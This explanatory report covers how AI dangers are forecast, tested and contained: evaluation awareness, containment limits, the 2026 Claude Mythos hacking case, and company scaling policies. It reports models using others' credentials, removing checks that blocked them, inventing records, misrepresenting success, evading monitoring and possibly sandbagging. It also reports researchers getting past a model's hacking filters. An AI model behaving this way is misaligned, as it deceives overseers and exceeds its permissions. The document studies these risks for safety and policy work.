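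The explanation may be that models often misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, so the exact gaps are less reliable than the results of this experiment.

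Evaluators therefore cannot subtract a standard amount from every score. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* raises this worry about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, whose results on some biology tests fell slightly. A slight fall has many innocent explanations, but they are harder to confirm when a model can tell it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

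### Use inside the company

A test before public release may come months after a company's staff have begun using the model, which is too late for some of the most serious risks. An AI that speeds up the design of its successors does so inside the company, whether or not the public ever gets access. An untested model could also get out through theft or carelessness, and CFG cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA as a precedent.

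In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have co-written work with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that companies have often not applied safeguards when using their models internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later, in November 2026, treats internal use as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

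CFG wants governments to intervene earlier still, by defining which systems are too risky to develop and requiring safety guarantees before training begins. That would avoid the problem of late testing, but regulators would have to rely on capability forecasts, which have all the weaknesses described in the previous sections.

### Abilities that nobody has listed

Evaluations built on threat models are best at detecting when a predicted ability arrives earlier or later than expected. A company that runs the same hacking tests every few weeks will probably notice if hacking ability arrives a year early, but it needs other methods to find abilities that none of its threat models cover.

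One way to look for such abilities is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave but have no fixed list of tasks to follow. OpenAI now gives part of this work to AI agents with large amounts of computing power. According to Infobae, these agents found that models had used other people's credentials to finish tasks, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records without telling the user. Nobody had to imagine each of these behavioural faults in advance. But a red team still has to recognise a problem, which would be difficult if the new ability lay outside its members' expertise.

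OpenAI has also developed a way to test how a model might behave once released. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how researchers take real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They then search the replies for problems. Because the conversations come from ordinary use, the range of situations covered depends largely on how many conversations the researchers sample, and less on what they thought to test. Using real conversations also appears to make models less likely to suspect a test.

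However, the method can only find problems that occur fairly often, as OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* acknowledges, while a targeted test can look for very rare ones. The method also replays requests made to an older model. These may not include tasks that only the new model can do, so the method is weakest for new abilities.

Monitoring after release fills part of that gap. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2% of sessions (roughly 170) contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about the same share contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Real use produces situations that no evaluator would have invented, but by then people already have the model. A sample of this size would also probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

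### Who checks the testers

Companies still do much of the testing themselves, and the outsiders who check them depend on their cooperation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. It proposes three levels of access so that reports can state clearly what an evaluator was able to do. These range from only sending the model inputs and reading its replies to examining its internal workings and receiving comprehensive information. Reporting the level of access would at least let readers distinguish a thorough search from a brief one.

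A section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR, an outside reviewer, found in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, mainly because the staff survey was weak and the report neglected partial automation, both discussed in the previous section. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a small sample.

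METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. The second reason wasn't available when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic may have made the right decision, but its report did not show that it had good enough grounds at the time.

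### What testing has caught

The benefits of testing are easy to overlook because when a company finds and fixes a fault, there is no disaster to study. Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. It changed what the models would refuse, and Zvi considers the problem partly mitigated. The developers who added biological safeguards in 2025 also did not wait for proof of danger. AISI's tests gave the British government its own evidence of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's account.

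A test that underestimates every model can still be useful for comparing them. If evaluators run the same tasks with the same tools and a wide range of budgets, a sharp rise in scores from one model to the next is a warning, even if neither model's full capability is known. The developer then has a reason to delay release, run harder tests or restrict access before anyone has demonstrated the full danger.

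## Is there a limit in principle to what can be foreseen or contained?

Some writers argue that, in principle, AI cannot be controlled before it causes harm. If they are right, better tests and forecasts would be of limited use. They base their arguments on the mathematics of computation, on how late evidence about a new technology arrives, or on how small risks add up. These arguments rule out some things a government might hope for, such as a program that can certify any AI system as safe, but they do not show that control must fail.

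### Why a perfect harm detector cannot exist

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the algorithm on its own code and then did the opposite, looping forever if the answer was "stops" and stopping if the answer was "loops", so either answer would be wrong. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

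*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that containment is impossible. Suppose an algorithm called Harm could always tell whether a program would harm humans. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then carries out a harmful act. The new program harms humans if T stops, and otherwise never reaches the harmful step. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T, so it cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can always determine when it is safe to let it act.

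Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever leak a password or, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, whether it is superintelligent. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that no person could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This argument applies only to exact decisions. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction is still possible, and that people can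 strive for "Safer AI" even if completely safe AI is unattainable. His result limits regulators less than it might seem to, because they mostly need to predict outcomes, but defenders who want to block an attack need to predict some of the system's specific actions.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof about harm covers all possible programs at once. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about containment, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what it will do, and engineers successfully reason about much more complicated software every day.

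Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, works only for restricted programs such as train schedulers, whereas a superintelligence would have to be general. However, they define containment as blocking harmful programs while allowing all harmless ones. A containment system that may block some harmless programs does not need to detect harm perfectly, and one that blocks everything is perfectly safe. The practical problem is how much useful work such a system has to block.

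*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines the limits of certifying that a program is safe. A gatekeeper who watches a program will eventually catch any forbidden action, but no amount of uneventful watching proves that the program will never take one. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A checker can determine whether a program will take a forbidden action within a set time, but in the worst case an infallible checker needs about as long as it would take to run the program for that time.

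Gatekeepers can still approve programs from a restricted class that they know how to check. The eBPF verifier, which guards the core of an operating system, admits only extensions it can prove safe. Such checks can reject a larger share of safe systems as complexity grows. In Pérez-Acle's study of tiny artificial systems, the simplest check admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

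He also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and found that monitoring each for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. He concludes that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but a capable AI model that recognises tests may be more like an adversary than like a random program.

### Systems built to be checked

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from proven components instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. A standard neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops, so in principle somebody could check its output for every input. But an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, and at 1,000 bits that is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The paper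 therefore suggests adding a judge, a program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one.

The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that running a network in a loop, as an AI agent does, can destroy the guarantee that it stops. Limiting the number of steps restores that guarantee. The preprint acknowledges that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For an agent that acts in the world, the judge would have to predict the consequences of each action, which is most of the original problem.

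Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee for a fixed system may not hold once the system modifies itself. He argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether the next change will preserve safety, and that an AI supervisor capable of checking the change would need checking too. This result also concerns arbitrary systems, so a developer could still accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita counts that as a sacrifice of generality, and it would severely restrict a company that wanted AI to design its own successors freely.

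Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also recommends a separate proof for each case, arguing that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity. His theorem shows only that a verifier cannot prove both that a very complex case complies and that the case is complex. Proving the complexity is already known to be impossible on its own, so the theorem does not rule out certifying compliance alone. For example, a computer can check whether a car obeyed a speed limit however complex the traffic was.

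### What a guarantee would need

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, say that a safety guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, that minimum is about 37% after 1,000 steps.

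Engineers already write such specifications for aircraft controllers and collision avoidance in robots. A specification for "harm" is much harder to write. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes a proposal that DNA synthesis machines formally verify that their products are safe for humans as asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". If that is even roughly right, formal proof will not be available in time to protect anyone from an engineered pandemic.

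Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But people may be unable to read an accurate model inside a neural network, and a verifier has to cover every possible plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* advises extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can also cover only some modules of a system, and this more modest use seems realistic. Developers might verify the software that isolates a model or shuts it down, without verifying the model itself.

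Without a proof, people can still rely on statistics and engineering experience. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues cite American bridges as an example of what better theory can achieve. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the later failure rate is below 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders could study their collapses and try again, and a civilisation might not get a second attempt.

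### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects even technologies people eventually understand well. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies, habits and infrastructure have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, give the example of the internet, where early technical decisions persisted even as risks emerged.

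Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" is the current form of this problem. In an earlier edition of their safety report, quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, they warn that waiting for stronger evidence could even "make mitigation impossible". That would be worse than Collingridge's original problem, in which late control was costly but still possible.

In one respect, AI is easier to correct than a road network. Companies replace their models within months, so they can regularly use what they learned from one model to change the design of the next. This helps with harms that start small and recur, but not with an ability that is disastrous when it first appears.

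Collingridge's own answer was to rely less on forecasting and preserve the ability to change course. A company can restrict a model in a day if it runs the model on its own computers, but nobody can recall published weights. Delaying a release is also usually reversible, since the company can still release the model later. But a hosted model can become hard to withdraw once hospitals or armies depend on it, because withdrawing it could itself do serious damage.

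Governments and companies can also test for danger before a model is released. Suppose a release gains 10 units of value if the model is harmless and loses 200 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 4%. Immediate release has an expected value of 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6. Suppose a test catches half of all dangerous models, never flags a harmless one, and causes a delay that loses one unit. If the developer withholds any model that fails, the expected value rises to 0.96 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 − 1 = 4.6. If the developer would release the model anyway, the test only adds the delay, and the expected value falls to 0.6.

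Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of adverse events. They also recommend thresholds that governments can revise. They add that evidence does not have to consist of observed harm, because people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without seeing one explode. AI researchers have nothing as reliable as nuclear physics to base predictions on, but the example is still a good argument against waiting for casualties before acting.

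### Small risks taken repeatedly

A risk that seems tolerable for one model may be too high across a long series of models. If each of n models has an independent probability p of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per model, the chance of at least one disaster across fifty models is about 39%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this risk.

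The result depends heavily on whether the risk changes from one model to the next. In this table the first model always carries a 1% risk.

| Number of models | Risk stays at 1% | Each model is 10% less risky than the last | Each model is 5% riskier than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 25 | 22% | 9% | 38% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% | 88% |

Suppose the first in a series of AI models has a 1% chance of causing disaster. If every later model carries the same risk, disaster becomes almost certain in the long run, but if the risk falls by a tenth with each model, the total never reaches 10%, however many models follow. Safety research can therefore limit the total risk without eliminating it from any single model, but it has to reduce the risk quickly and keep doing so while capabilities grow.

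The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful because companies use similar methods. Suppose there is a 20% chance that these methods are fundamentally unsafe, in which case each model carries a 5% risk, and an 80% chance that there is no risk. The average risk for a single model is still 1%, but the risk over fifty models is about 18% instead of 39%. Ten safe models in a row would be only weak evidence that the methods are sound, reducing the 20% to about 13%.

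Combining safeguards helps less when their failures are correlated. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, independent failure rates multiply, so two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would both fail only once in 10,000 cases. But if the same trick defeats both, the second adds no protection against it.

To keep the total risk from fifty models below 1%, each would have to carry a risk of no more than about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate from experience alone would take about 15,000 releases without a disaster, so regulators would have to infer it from tests of individual safeguards and an understanding of how the system works. The count also has to include every developer's models. A company that releases two models may regard its own 2% risk as acceptable, although the world bears the risk from all fifty.

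### Precaution or expected value?

In an expected-value calculation, releasing a model is worthwhile if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, where p is the probability of a disaster, B is the benefit of release and L is the loss from the disaster. The break-even probability is therefore B/(B + L), which is about 0.1% if a disaster would be about 1,000 times as bad as the model is good. A decision-maker needs to know only whether p is above or below that level.

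Experts may disagree about the size of the risk. If half of them put it at 0.01% and half at 2%, and the decision-maker trusts both groups equally, the average is about 1%, ten times the break-even level of 0.1%. Because the higher estimate dominates the average, calculating expected value often leads to more caution than its critics suppose. But if the decision-maker gives the pessimists a weight of only 4%, the average falls just below 0.1% and release looks acceptable. The calculation doesn't determine the right weight. If the possible loss is large enough, the method can also rule out almost anything because of a tiny, made-up probability.

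The precautionary principle is meant for cases like this. A mild version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Few supporters of expected value would object to that. A stricter version forbids an activity until its proponents prove it safe. Pérez-Acle's result is a problem for this version because no checker can prove every safe program safe, so the rule would permanently ban some harmless systems.

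In the best-known objection to the strict version of the precautionary principle, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that inaction also carries risks, so the principle forbids every option, including the precautions it requires. Alfonseca and colleagues name epidemics, poverty and climate change as problems that superintelligent machines might help to solve. A rule that kept a model from helping to create a pandemic might also keep it from helping to find a vaccine.

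This objection defeats precaution as a universal rule. But people can end a delay once they have better evidence and may never be able to undo a collapse, which still favours precaution about irreversible steps, unless waiting would itself allow a catastrophe or let a less careful developer take the lead. Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to show safety only above certain thresholds of risk or capability. A regulator could likewise accept ordinary test results for a hosted model with restricted access, but demand much stronger evidence before anyone publishes the same model's weights.

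## Was the 2026 leap in AI hacking ability foreseen, and was it contained?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. Hacking had been on lists of dangerous AI abilities for years, a government institute tested the model early, and Anthropic wanted to contain it. Few emergent capabilities will arrive in more favourable conditions, so this case is a useful test of whether anyone can govern them.

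### A by-product of better coding

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to hack, and that its skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Nobody outside the company can check this, but it is plausible because debugging and hacking skills overlap closely. Anthropic probably could not have avoided the ability without giving up some of the coding skill it wanted. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, the British government's testing institute, sees the same pattern in other companies' models.

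An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, a working way to use it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, it built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the number of attempts in this benchmark as 250, which would make the success rate about 72%. It also says that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection around web pages, and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

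Anthropic's staff spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Company engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program, and had a complete exploit the next morning. These engineers could leave the skilled work to the model, whereas novices in the Hong trial had AI advice but still had to do the laboratory work themselves.

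### What outsiders measured

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed.

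The practice networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, and does not know how it would perform against strong defences. This significantly limits the finding, but some hospitals and local utilities have such weakly defended networks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Although the intervals overlap, Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. It thinks some people saw little difference between the two because they looked at results from an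 early version, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI is less certain that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools.

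The sceptics therefore have a reasonable case about finding flaws, but a much weaker one about exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted it.

### On the list, but early

AISI had been tracking the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether these results are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

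Four doublings take 32 months at the November rate and about 19 at the revised February rate, so even before Anthropic announced anything, a government department planning for that level of ability would have had about 13 fewer months to prepare. AISI also had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, so AISI could not use them to measure how much further the model's ability went.

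Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, thinks close observers had little reason to be surprised. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he calls the model "right about on trend" for its size and training compute. He says people had discussed and forecast expert-level hacking by AI for years, which is why the plan featured the issue prominently.

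Ball's claim and Epoch AI's seven months can both be right, because they use different trends. Epoch AI tracks ability over time, whereas Ball asks what a model of a given size should be able to do. A company that trains an unusually large model early could be ahead of the first trend and exactly on the second. Ball gives no figures, so his claim is hard to test. Even if he is right, a regulator would have needed to know what Anthropic was about to train to predict the date from his trend.

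Anthropic had some warning, because early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable in general. The company held a 24-hour safety review before allowing widespread use by its staff on 24 February. The public had much less warning. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was accurate, but staff were already using the new model, to which it did not apply.

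Philip Fox, who writes about AI policy, argues in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the model illustrates a "dangerous threshold effect". In his account, the risk grew for several years while people dismissed it as a matter of benchmarks with no real-world effect, and then that position suddenly stopped being defensible. This is compatible with Ball's account, because an attack that needs many steps in a row can keep failing while the model gets steadily better at each step.

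One of Anthropic's tests gave credit for partial progress. The company regularly ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crashes they could cause from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of the program. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at level 1 and about 100 at level 2, but only one at level 3. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten separate targets. The earlier results showed that models had completed the first stages of an attack, but the two models scored about the same, so there was little indication of when a later one would complete the rest.

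The model's hacking ability came seven months early and was stronger than the trend implied, though seven months is a small error for a technology forecast. Its methods were mostly familiar. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers but found that it had not uncovered entirely new classes of flaw. The larger failure was that, despite years of general warnings, nobody had repaired enough old software before the ability arrived.

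### A head start for defenders

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It monitored partners for misuse but did not automatically block dangerous requests, because defenders need to make many of the same requests as attackers.

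The project quickly found more flaws than people could repair. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), in which Anthropic announced about 150 more participants, reports that the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic also searched open-source software itself. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of repairs for 97 of the flaws (6%), according to a mailing-list message, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Maintainers had patched a larger share of the flaws it had reported as high or critical in severity, 75 of 530 (14%), according to a passage of Anthropic's May update reposted on longform.social.

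Anthropic attributes the slow patching to people's limited capacity to check reports and to design and distribute fixes. Many open-source maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) finds it odd that almost nothing had been patched, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it.

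Both points have some merit. The totals were counted only 45 days after the announcement, and Anthropic allows up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before it publishes the details, so a low share of repairs is unsurprising. It also has a good reason not to describe unrepaired flaws in public. However, 97 repairs in 45 days is about two a day, and at that pace the other 1,499 would take almost two more years. The pace may well have improved, but new reports were also arriving.

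A patch also protects only the people who install it. Publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can turn known flaws into exploits before most users have updated. Utilities with old equipment are especially exposed. Project Glasswing helped large technology companies most directly, because they can search and fix their own code.

Ball reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jay Powell, called an urgent meeting of bank leaders about the model's possible effect on financial stability. They responded quickly to the announcement, but Anthropic's staff had by then been using an early version of the model for six weeks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Fox found no company or government from Europe or any other "middle power" among the known members,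 although AISI had access for testing. Banks and power companies elsewhere had to rely on repairs that Americans chose to make and share.

### The lead over rivals

Anthropic could restrict its own model but not the same ability in other companies' models. On 30 April, just over three weeks after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, comparable to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had compared it with the early version of Mythos Preview, and the stronger version that partners received kept a clear lead at building exploits. By 1 July, a Chinese model had matched a leading American one on important hacking benchmarks, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back*.

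Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5's release did not cause a catastrophe. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it does not show that restricting Mythos Preview was unnecessary. GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at exploitation, defenders had received a few weeks' notice, and criminals may need time to learn to use a new tool.

Anthropic also ended its own restriction on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, when it released two versions of a model modestly better at hacking. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with extra filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Both used the same underlying model, so the public version's security depended on those filters.

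### The Commerce Department's restriction

Three days later, on 12 June, the US Department of Commerce placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's filters. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

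The government lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June, it allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it removed the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic still had to coordinate wider access to Mythos 5 with the government.

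The episode showed that a government can stop a hosted model within a day, but it is less clear that this was the right model to stop. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the order removed help that attackers could easily get elsewhere. It also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it for defence. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the report, but it also says the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

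The government might reasonably have preferred to pause first and investigate afterwards, since a pause of under three weeks is reversible and a major attack might not be. But companies had no published standard for when such a pause would begin or end. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment" and reports that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Fortune (2026) saw a continuing risk for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, that officials could switch off its models at any time.

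### One company's choice

The government did not act until June. In April, Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos Preview. The system card states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", meaning that the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks did not require it. Anthropic also decided who would receive the model, which flaws to report first, how much to tell the public and when to sell a version to everyone.

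The decision seems to have been responsible, and it was expensive if, as Fox assumes, the model cost over $1 billion to train. It may also have benefited Anthropic, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell gets a great deal of attention. The arrangement is weak whatever Anthropic's motives were. Fox quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who says that without government oversight "we are entirely at the mercy of individual CEOs".

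Within a month, two American companies had made opposite decisions about models that AISI considered comparable at hacking. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic held Mythos Preview back. If OpenAI had reached this level first and sold its model to the public, defenders might have had no head start. After the June restriction, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious failures of its safeguards quickly. It also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, because its promises do not bind its competitors.

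## Do AI companies stop when a danger threshold is reached?

Anthropic decided for itself to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, and another company might have decided differently. The large AI companies have published policies that are supposed to make such decisions more predictable. These policies grew out of the if-then commitment, in which a company names a dangerous ability before any of its models has it, tests new models for it, and promises a set response if a model has it. A company can agree to a halt more easily before it has spent a billion dollars on the model.

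In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each concluded that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds. Neither stopped development altogether, though both paused training and held back models, often for reasons that had little to do with the thresholds.

### What the companies promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing kind of severe harm much more likely, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards are. An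 internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far less than the collapse of a civilisation, so in principle the thresholds should take effect well before a capability could endanger one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work similarly. In March 2025 the company promised to add new security measures before releasing a model that could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies more on regular reporting. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and keeps a roadmap of safety goals, according to Zvi's *Anthropic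 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, must approve big advances in capability.

The new version also dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause if it could not make a model safe. Anthropic would now delay "as needed" while it is ahead of its competitors, according to wording quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a largely speculative post on the forum LessWrong. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and a safety problem that took eight months to fix, such a rule would let it proceed with five months of work left. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

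OpenAI also has an exception for competition, but it is narrower. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

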